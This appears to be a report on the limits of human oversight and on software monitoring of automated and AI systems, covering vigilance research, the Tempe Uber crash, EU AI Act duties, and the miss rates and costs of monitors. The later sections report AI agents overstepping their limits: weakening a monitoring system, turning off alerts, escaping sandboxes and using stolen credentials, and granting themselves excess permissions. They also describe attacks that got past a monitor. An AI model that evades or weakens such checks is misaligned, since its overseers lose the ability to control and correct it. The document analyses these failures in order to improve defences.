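Ranking alerts and raising the threshold stop the same number of frauds within the hour, but staff with a ranked queue can return to the remaining alerts later, which may help them find the accounts behind the frauds. Raising the threshold removes that chance but leaves a queue that staff can finish, so it makes sense when the alerts below the threshold would never be reviewed anyway. Ranking fails if the risk score has the same errors as the detector. Software can do the ranking, but it then needs supervision for its own errors.

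When one cause explains many alerts, reviewing them as a group is the most efficient use of reviewers' time. But one decision then covers cases that may differ, and a criminal could hide a fraudulent payment in a group that looks like payroll.

Reserve staff are of limited help. To review all 600 alerts within the hour, the bank would need 50 reviewers from the start, 40 of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Employees with other jobs at the bank would be a cheaper reserve, but they would need recent practice to be useful. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that regulators should make sure robotaxi companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also want additional permit requirements once fleets pass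 a certain size. That seems reasonable, since the same event can produce a larger surge in a larger fleet.

Slowing the system is the only remedy here that gives reviewers more time. Reviewers take five hours to clear all 600 payments, so each legitimate customer waits two and a half hours on average. If an hour's delay costs $50 and a fraud costs $10,000, the delays cost about $71,000, while stopping 24 more frauds than random order would saves $240,000. The bank could also combine slowing with ranking by holding only the 240 payments with the highest risk scores. If these include 24 of the frauds, the delays cost about $11,000. Holding all 600 would stop 6 more frauds, saving another $60,000 but adding about $60,000 in delays, so the two options have about the same net benefit.

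Waymo's changes since the blackout use several of these remedies. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, and Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo director who said that cars at dark lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This is a form of grouping, since one decision about the region replaces hundreds of separate confirmations. It also removes the separate human check at each intersection, even where a fire crew is working or a crash has just happened. Waymo has told the city that it has also introduced a triage system for ranking problems and more training for hotline dispatchers. A sudden rise in requests about dark lights now triggers an internal alert so that the company can act sooner.

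These changes are sensible, but they mostly address a blackout. The next surge may have another cause, such as crowds and closed roads, and an instruction about dark traffic lights wouldn't help much with those. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports gridlock involving Waymo cars during the city's Fourth of July celebrations, after which the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies.

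A limit based on queue length would work whatever the cause. If a team clears 120 alerts an hour and an alert can safely wait 30 minutes, the queue should never exceed 60. Software can count the waiting alerts and slow the system before they reach that number. A bank could do this by holding payments, and a robotaxi company by refusing new trips and parking empty cars out of traffic while remote staff can still keep up. Stopping the cars where they are would add to the problem.

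## People at the dashboard: attention, understanding and authority

Slowing the system gives reviewers more time for each case, but they may still overlook a fault, misread it, lack the power to stop it, or prefer not to. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person supervises a system effectively if and only if they meet four requirements, which help to distinguish these failures.

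Causal power means that the person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button or a complaint form that nobody reads doesn't provide it. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it. Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive to the task. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests.

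The table applies these requirements to an analyst at the bank on the morning its software pays every invoice twice.

| The analyst fails to | Because | Requirement missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Their mind wanders after hours of normal totals | Self-control |
| Understand | They take the high total for the usual month-end rush | Epistemic access |
| Act | Only a manager can halt payments, and the manager is on a plane | Causal power |
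| Want to act | Their bonus depends on clearing all payments by noon | Fitting intentions |

Each failure needs a different remedy. Training wouldn't help the analyst who can't reach the manager, and a stop button wouldn't help the one with the bonus. But the failures can be hard to tell apart. An analyst may also fail to notice a problem because the display leaves out the relevant figure, which is a lack of epistemic access. And people who see a system work well for months may stop checking it, which Sterz and colleagues say could count as a failure of self-control or of intentions.

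They also argue that the first three requirements together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. The analyst who couldn't halt the payments is therefore not responsible for the loss, even if the job description assigns that responsibility. People seem to share this intuition. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment about supervising a drone that crashed, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

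### Watching, sharing attention and searching

Psychologists have studied failures to notice since the Second World War, when British radar operators missed more submarines the longer they watched. Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). He had 25 men watch a pointer that jumped once a second around a blank dial. They had to press a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened twelve times each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three, so most of the decline came early in the two-hour watch.

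*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which a total of 40 people used a simple flight simulator. In the main experiment, participants had other work to do, steering and managing fuel, while software watched the engine gauges and dealt with most faults. Participants caught about a third of the faults the software missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability rose and fell every ten minutes. In the other experiment, the gauges were their only task, and they caught nearly all of the missed faults whether or not reliability varied.

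So the participants were able to see the faults but gave their attention to other tasks. This is partly sensible, because watching reliable software as closely as unreliable software takes attention away from those tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research, found the same complacency in experts as in novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure it.

People are also more likely to miss faults when faults are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked a small group of volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, a quick "no" is nearly always right, so people stop searching sooner.

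Some of these misses may come from people pressing the wrong key. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. But Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect among radiologists, who missed 30% of the cancers when test mammograms were mixed into a clinic's normal workload, where cancer is rare, and 12% when they read the same images in a set where half showed cancer.

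Critics have long doubted that the decline over time carries over from the laboratory to real work. Peter Hancock argued in 2013 that researchers largely create it by making people watch dull displays they didn't choose and can't change. A trial by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) supports that doubt. It covered mammograms of about 1.2 million women in England, each read by two people. In half of the batches, the second reader went through the images in a different order, so that each reader would be fresh for the images the other read when tired. This made no difference to the number of cancers found, and detection did not fall as readers worked through a batch.

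The difference may come from the work. A radiologist has to make a decision about every image and can usually take a break, whereas Mackworth's men had nothing to do until the pointer jumped. A person watching a dashboard of normal totals is much like Mackworth's men. Someone working through an alert queue is more like the radiologist, so the rarity of real faults probably affects their work more than the length of the shift does.

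### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automating part of a job can make the rest harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the others to people, including stepping in when the automation fails, often in situations its designers didn't foresee.

To intervene in an automated process, an operator needs manual skill, which fades without use. They also need an up-to-date picture of the process. People who run it by hand build this picture as they work, but someone who only monitors it has to assemble the picture under pressure. Operators must also know how the process responds to different actions, which they learn mainly through frequent practice. The first operators of an automated plant may have all of this because they used to run it manually, but their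 successors never ran it that way. Companies also often automate a task because the system does it better than people, and then ask people to check the system.

If a bank's staff correct 50 payment errors a year by hand and new software deals with 49 of them, the staff lose 98% of their practice. The remaining error is probably the hardest, since the software couldn't handle it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

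Current evidence on AI supports the first step of this argument better than the last. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents let people finish programming tasks without understanding the code. It warns that working this way for longer could weaken their skills, but the experiment did not test this.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, avoiding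 it would have required harder braking than the system's specifications allowed. Uber had designed the system not to brake in such an emergency, even to reduce the force of the impact, and relied on the operator to intervene.

The operator was looking down toward her phone until about one second before impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. That was far too late to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 195 feet to stop from 45 mph, and the car covered that distance in three seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

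Bainbridge's argument about attention fits this case well. Uber asked the operator to sit idle while software that usually drove adequately took her around a test route for the second time that night, and the NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Bainbridge's argument about skill fits less well, because the NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and knowledge as factors, and most drivers can brake for a pedestrian. The decline in attention over time that Mackworth found doesn't explain much either, since the trip had lasted only about 19 minutes and the NTSB found that the operator's phone had distracted her throughout.

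Of the four requirements, the operator had causal power, since the pedals and steering wheel worked. She could have seen Herzberg if she had looked. Her self-control or her intentions failed, and the criminal law looked no further than that. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

But Uber relied on the operator's attention as the last defence and did little to support it. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. According to Fortune (2019), it had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and its self-driving unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and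 lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. A camera inside the car recorded where the operator was looking, so Uber could have checked whether its operators watched the road.

### People supervising AI agents

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The code had to pass automated checks before it was handed in, and participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects, or 39%.

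The researchers traced how far people got in each case:

| Step reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these steps. Nearly everyone did some checking, so most misses were not simple inattention. The most common reason for a miss was that people checked the wrong things. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but charging an amount and refunding all of it would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, people produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

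These are failures of understanding, and participants rarely noticed them. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. That fits Bainbridge's view that supervisors need skill in the underlying work, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. The study is good evidence about how checking goes wrong, but its overall rate of 39% is a poor guide to detection elsewhere, since the rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

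Approving an agent's individual commands seems to produce even less scrutiny. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most commands are harmless, so this rate by itself is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

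This looks like the laboratory findings on complacency and rare targets, in a much larger sample. But the testers worked in a study environment, with none of their own code at risk. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic also published the result in support of a product that replaces most of these approvals with automatic checks. The experiment shows that people can click through an obvious danger at a high rate, but the rate could be considerably lower among developers protecting their own systems.

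The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Many of those rejections probably concern taste or missing features rather than safety. Still, users may have more reason to read a plan, because it is a single decision about something they care about, than to read each of the dozens of permission requests that interrupt them about details.

Anthropic's earlier finding was that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often. They may do so because they trust the agent more, but the company acknowledges that some may have just preferred automatic approval to the default setting.

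How often users intervene is a poor measure of how well they supervise, as a separate set of real coding sessions shows. In *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and objected to its work after about 46% of prompts, even in sessions where it wrote all the code. Yet a security scanner found that those sessions introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote the code themselves. The difference may partly reflect the kinds of project people give to agents, but vulnerabilities remained despite the frequent objections.

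Unlike these studies, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* shows what supervision is like as a job. It followed eight university tutors who each had to review at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive, and one compared it to a chore. They were also unsure what counted as good behavior by the assistant. One tutor realised that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and seen it the opposite way in another.

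The tutors' greatest concern was whether their comments had any effect. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it change the assistant, so the researchers used it for only one update, in the ninth week. They also added features such as a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing them with other tutors. Most tutors then felt more competent, but the doubt about their influence remained. This is useful evidence about motivation, and hence about fitting intentions. The study did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, and with eight tutors at one university, it can't show how common such feelings are.

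### What Article 14 demands

Lawmakers have made human supervision a legal duty despite such findings. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

To the extent appropriate, the system must enable the people assigned to oversee it to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and to stop the system in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must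 assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

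The two articles cover causal power and epistemic access in some detail, but the other two requirements much less. Being aware of automation bias doesn't enable a person to resist it for eight hours, and neither article limits how many cases someone may have to review in an hour or how an employer may reward them. A company could satisfy much of the wording with a clear display, a training course and a stop button, and still have a supervisor who approves everything.

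### Whether the duty legitimises bad systems

Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies from around the world and found that they generally rely on people to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes. According to Green, the evidence mostly shows that people can't do this. They defer to wrong outputs, override right ones and sometimes add their own biases. The requirement then gives little protection, but it allows a government to justify adopting a flawed system by saying that a person is in charge. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on that person instead of on the agency or the vendor.

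Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence.

Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but read the evidence as mixed. In some studies, operators did identify errors by automated systems, and researchers have learned more about the conditions that help. In one method, software proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the software uses it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people made more accurate decisions when limited to this set. Defenders can also argue that, because Article 14 uses the word "effectively", a supervisor who can't reduce the risk doesn't meet the legal standard,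 so a company can't use the law as an excuse for relying on one.

Gaube and colleagues likewise treat human oversight as one layer of a larger risk management system, not as a control that can deal with every risk. They share Green's worry that poor designs give people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on enforcement. Green's criticism is right if regulators accept an organisation chart and a training certificate, but if they ask for evidence that supervisors catch faults, the defenders' reading of the law comes close to what he wants. The Tempe case shows how easily the last person in the chain can be held responsible. An attentive operator would probably have helped, so the case doesn't show that Uber should have removed the operator. Uber needed better evidence that its operators stayed attentive, and it needed working automatic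 braking in case they didn't.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Planted faults.** Airports use software that projects images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags, partly to keep screeners alert. The experiments on rare targets suggest this might work because it makes targets less rare. In follow-up experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with immediate feedback, reduced the misses that followed. A bank could plant test cases among its fraud alerts in the same way. If 1% of an analyst's alerts are real frauds and the bank adds five harmless test frauds to every 100 alerts, the share that deserves action rises to 5.7%. At five minutes each, the tests add 25 minutes of work per 100 original alerts.

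However, the effect may fade quickly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. Participants also improved from 28% to 51% after the researchers showed them the results of their first three tasks, though practice may explain some of that. Both findings support frequent tests with prompt feedback over an annual exercise.

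Mackworth's findings are a good reason to rotate people who passively watch a display. Men who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance. The English mammogram trial gives less reason to expect rotation to help people who make a decision on every case. Rotation also creates handovers, which carry risks. At Citigroup, one desk had handed over to another eight minutes before the $444 billion error appeared.

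Halfway through a flight simulator experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) gave some participants manual control of the engine task for ten minutes, then returned it to the software. These participants afterwards caught more of the faults that the software missed than people who had only monitored it. A bank could similarly have analysts process a few payments by hand each week, which would also preserve some of the practice that Bainbridge thought automation removes.

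Another option is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the system's answer. Sterz and colleagues report that this partly counters the influence of the system's answer but also makes the system less popular with its users. The activity has to be relevant to the possible fault, because having an analyst click a box every ten minutes would show little more than that they were awake.

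**Protected authority to stop.** Accountability can discourage intervention. If analysts have to write a report whenever they stop a payment but never when they approve one, Sterz and colleagues' analysis suggests that some will approve doubtful payments to avoid explaining themselves. A bank can ask for the same short explanation in both cases and promise not to penalise stops made in good faith.

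Promising not to blame people for stopping may not be enough to make them stop. Many airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for instance because the aircraft is too fast, and promise not to blame them for doing so. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation (2017) found that pilots continued to land in about 97% of unstable approaches. Most of these landings end safely, so pilots probably learn that they can ignore the rule. Where an unnecessary stop does little harm, it is safer to make stopping the default than to rely on people to choose it.

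Requiring reviewers to close a set number of cases can make careful work impossible. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

At work, the same pressure can produce quick approvals. If a proper review takes five minutes and a quick approval takes 30 seconds, an analyst who has to close 20 cases an hour can properly review only 11 and must quickly approve the other nine. The analyst will still be recorded as meeting the target. In the coding study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the defect, so the difference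 doesn't prove that slower reviewers catch more.

A better target would cap cases at the number a person can review properly, 12 an hour in this example. The bank could then judge analysts by how many planted faults they catch and by a second review of a random sample of their decisions. The sample should include both approvals and stops, since an analyst judged only on missed frauds could protect themselves by stopping everything.

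## Software that monitors software

Even if a bank limits its analysts to the cases they can review properly, something still has to check the rest. If the bank's systems take a million actions a day and each analyst can review 12 an hour, 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts will cover about 1% of them. Software can check every action, often before it takes effect, and its performance doesn't decline over a shift. Anthropic's paid testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands the company planted. Anthropic reports that its monitoring software blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

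### What each kind of monitor can recognise

Fixed rules check an action against conditions written in advance. A rule against paying the same invoice number twice would have stopped the bank's faulty update at the first duplicate. Such rules cost little to run and are easy to audit, but they catch only what their authors described. If a supplier bills twice for the same goods under two invoice numbers, the rule does not stop the second payment.

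Statistical anomaly detectors estimate what is normal and flag large departures from it. Suppose the bank makes 10,000 payments in an average hour, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 300. A detector that raises an alert above 10,900, three standard deviations over the average, would catch an update that doubled the number to 20,000, even if nobody had anticipated duplicate invoices. If the hourly totals follow a bell curve, it would raise about one false alarm a month. But if the update doubled only the 1% of payments that go to one supplier, the total would rise by just 100 and the detector would miss it. The detector also can't distinguish a fault from an unusually busy payday.

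An AI model can read another model's actions and compare them with what the user asked for. At Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. A monitoring model flagged the mismatch. A fixed rule against that role would also have blocked people who needed it, and an anomaly detector might not have flagged a single change of permissions. However, an AI model's judgments are harder to predict than a fixed rule's.

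Companies often combine these methods. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project, which are usually easy to review and reverse. An AI classifier checks most other actions before they run.

### When a second check adds protection

Suppose a company uses two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions, and stops an action if either check flags it. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the first check misses 100. If the second is independent of the first, it misses 10 of those 100, so the two together miss 1%.

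Now suppose the second check is certain to miss half of the first check's misses, perhaps because both rely on the same incorrect list of suppliers, and misses 10% of the other half. It then misses 55 of the 100:

joint miss rate = 0.10 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.055, or 5.5%

The second check now reduces missed harm by a factor of 1.8 instead of 10. Testing each check separately wouldn't reveal this, because the second could still miss 10% of all harmful actions. The company has to run both on the same cases and count the harmful actions that both miss.

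In Anthropic's experiment, the software missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers approved 110 of those 116. So 10.4% of the commands got past both, compared with the 9.5% expected if their misses had been independent. The testers rejected only 5% of the commands the software missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Some commands were probably harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous. Stopping every command that either the testers or the software rejected would have caught 89.6% of them, only slightly more than the 89.0% the software caught alone.

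Independence has several parts, and a monitor can have some without the others. The table gives examples from the bank.

| What to separate | Shared | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The monitor reads totals that the payment software calculates | The monitor reads statements from another bank |
| Method | The same AI model reads the invoices for both | The monitor compares invoice numbers by a fixed rule |
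| Permissions | The payment software can change the monitor's settings | Only a separate team can change them |
| Causes of failure | Both run on one server and receive the same updates | They run on different servers and receive updates on different days |

Separating the data can leave a monitor without the information to judge an action. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands, so the explanations can't persuade it that a dangerous command is safe. However, if an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic found that adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Withholding the users' messages along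 with the explanations and results reduced misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring system during two internal coding tasks. This is a good reason to deny agents permission to change a monitor's settings and to check those settings regularly.

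### What machine monitoring costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between kinds of work. OpenAI doesn't plan to bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. For a bank that spends $1 million a year on computing for its agents, 20% would be $200,000, enough to pay about two full-time reviewers at $400 a shift. At five minutes a case, they could check fewer than 200 cases a day between them.

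A company can reduce the cost by running a light check on everything and a full review only on what the light check flags:

overhead = cost of the light check + share flagged × cost of a full review

If a full review of all activity would add 20% to computing costs, but a light check that adds 1% flags only 5% of the activity for that review, the total overhead is 2%. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this approach for classifiers that look for policy violations in a model's output, and cut the classifiers' overhead from 23% to about 1%.

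Reserving full review for actions that a light check has flagged saves work but reduces detection, because the full review can't catch what the light check missed. Two independent checks that each miss 10% will together miss 19% if the company acts only when both flag an action. Anthropic's classifier has this two-stage design. In tests the company published in March 2026, the first stage missed 6.6% of real unauthorised actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage re-examined only the flagged actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

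OpenAI uses a partial remedy. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report on a post the company published on 29 October 2026, describes a first layer of small detectors that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sends whatever they flag to an AI reviewer, along with a random 5% of the rest. In the example above, this sample would raise the overhead from 2% to about 3%. If the first layer always missed a certain fault, the fault would have to occur 59 times before there was a 95% chance that the reviewer had examined it at least once. The sample is therefore useful for faults that recur often, but a single disastrous action that the first layer missed would have only a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. For some sensitive work, including the training of its most advanced models, OpenAI skips the first layer and sends everything to the reviewer.

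### What developers report about their own agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model took unwanted actions that the company's earlier tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. Because a series of permitted steps can still do harm, the company added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has examined it. The company also built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks.

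Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that the ones they missed were all low severity. It did not publish the number of cases or a detection rate. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behavior in the replays. OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so the test is weak evidence of how they would handle new ones.

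OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. But on the day it published this report, its staff found the stolen Hugging Face credentials. The attack had started in internal cybersecurity tests, where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misbehavior.

OpenAI has since expanded its coverage. The table gives the companies' own figures, as Anthropic, Anthropic, OpenAI and Diario TI report them.

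| | Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code | OpenAI's internal monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Actions that fixed rules don't already allow | All training by reinforcement learning, evaluations and tool use for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, most work by somewhat less capable models, and all internal use of its coding agent |
| Misses | 17% of 52 real unauthorised actions, 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks, 11% of 1,053 planted commands | No rate published |
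| False alarms | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | No rate published |
| Response time | Blocks an action before it runs | The most urgent alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes |
| Extra computing | A small amount for each action checked | Roughly 20% |

Anthropic's 17% is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 8% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had given permission. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

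The rate also depends heavily on the cases tested. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the system failed to block 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 81%. An AI model judged which actions were unauthorised, with some human verification. Such tasks are much harder than everyday work, so 81% is no better a general estimate than 17%, but it suggests the monitor is weak where permission is unclear.

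Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety software flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic monitor. But users generally chose their mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

A test of malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material provides less evidence about how well the monitor works. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models tested with the monitor on, but even with it off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the monitor had very little to prevent.

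OpenAI's published evidence mostly concerns how quickly its monitors raise alerts. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its current monitors, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment. In the real incident, the breach of Hugging Face came more than 30 hours after the first escape. No one outside OpenAI has published a check of this replay. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that in September the monitors flagged a real escape during training within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Developers also report limits to monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

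METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the version of the monitoring system that OpenAI used until 21 July. They found that about 10% of the coding traffic it was supposed to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. They did not evaluate the later changes.

### Whether software removes the human bottleneck

The argument that software can replace most human reviewers has five premises:

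1. Agents take more actions than people can check.
2. Software can check them all in time and at an acceptable cost.
3. Software catches at least as much of the harm as people would, including harm from faults that nobody foresaw.
4. Few of the actions it flags need a person's judgment.
5. The company can tell whether the monitor is working.

If all five claims are true, a company can add agents without adding reviewers. The claims about volume and cost are fairly well supported. Rao and colleagues list the difficulty of scaling human monitoring during rapid rollouts as a barrier, and many companies can afford an overhead of 20%.

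Whether monitoring software catches as much as human reviewers depends on how carefully they review. Anthropic's paid testers were a low standard for comparison. Anthropic concedes that its monitor is arguably worse for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A monitor built on the same AI model as the agent, or a close relative, may make the same mistakes as the agent. Yet it may be the best monitor available. OpenAI found that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than those built on two other models from the same family, although OpenAI had tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol. A company therefore shouldn't choose a weaker monitor just because it is different. It can use its strongest model and add a simple check that doesn't rely on an AI model, such as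 a cap on payments. The figures these companies have published don't measure how often an agent and its monitor make the same mistake.

AI models may recognise unforeseen faults better than rules or anomaly detectors can, because they can apply a general idea, such as staying within the user's request, to a new situation. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's monitor and shared some of its successful attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, Apollo tried other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened monitor caught about half of the attacks that the old version would have missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version would have caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the shared examples, but the new attacks came from the same team and probably resembled the old ones more than a truly unfamiliar fault would.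 OpenAI is still evaluating whether its first layer can detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour.

Anthropic avoids much of the need for people to resolve alerts by returning a blocked action to the agent with an explanation, so the agent can look for a safer way to continue. The user has to take over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about four actions in a session of 1,000 harmless ones would be blocked needlessly, and each block usually requires one more attempt.

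This works because a mistaken block does little harm. Pausing the training of an advanced model is much more expensive, so OpenAI has people investigate its most serious alerts. In August it said they were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. According to Diario TI, only alerts about the training of its most advanced models can wake someone at night. Because of false alarms, alerts about most other work reach staff only in working hours. OpenAI has switched off such notifications for internal use of its coding agent.

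An alert raised at 6 p.m. on a Friday could therefore wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. That is about twice as long as the warning that OpenAI's replay gave before the Hugging Face breach. Software can already pause some work without waiting for a person, and OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would do so if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. The safeguard would make the delay less dangerous, but someone would still have to decide whether to resume the work.

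Some alerts also need expert judgment. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that when a monitor flags a bank's agent for rejecting a new client, a reviewer has to decide whether the rejection was defensible or discriminatory. If one action in 100,000 needs this kind of review, a million actions a day produce ten cases, which one analyst can handle. Ten million actions produce 100 cases, and at five minutes each, that is more than one analyst can review in a shift.

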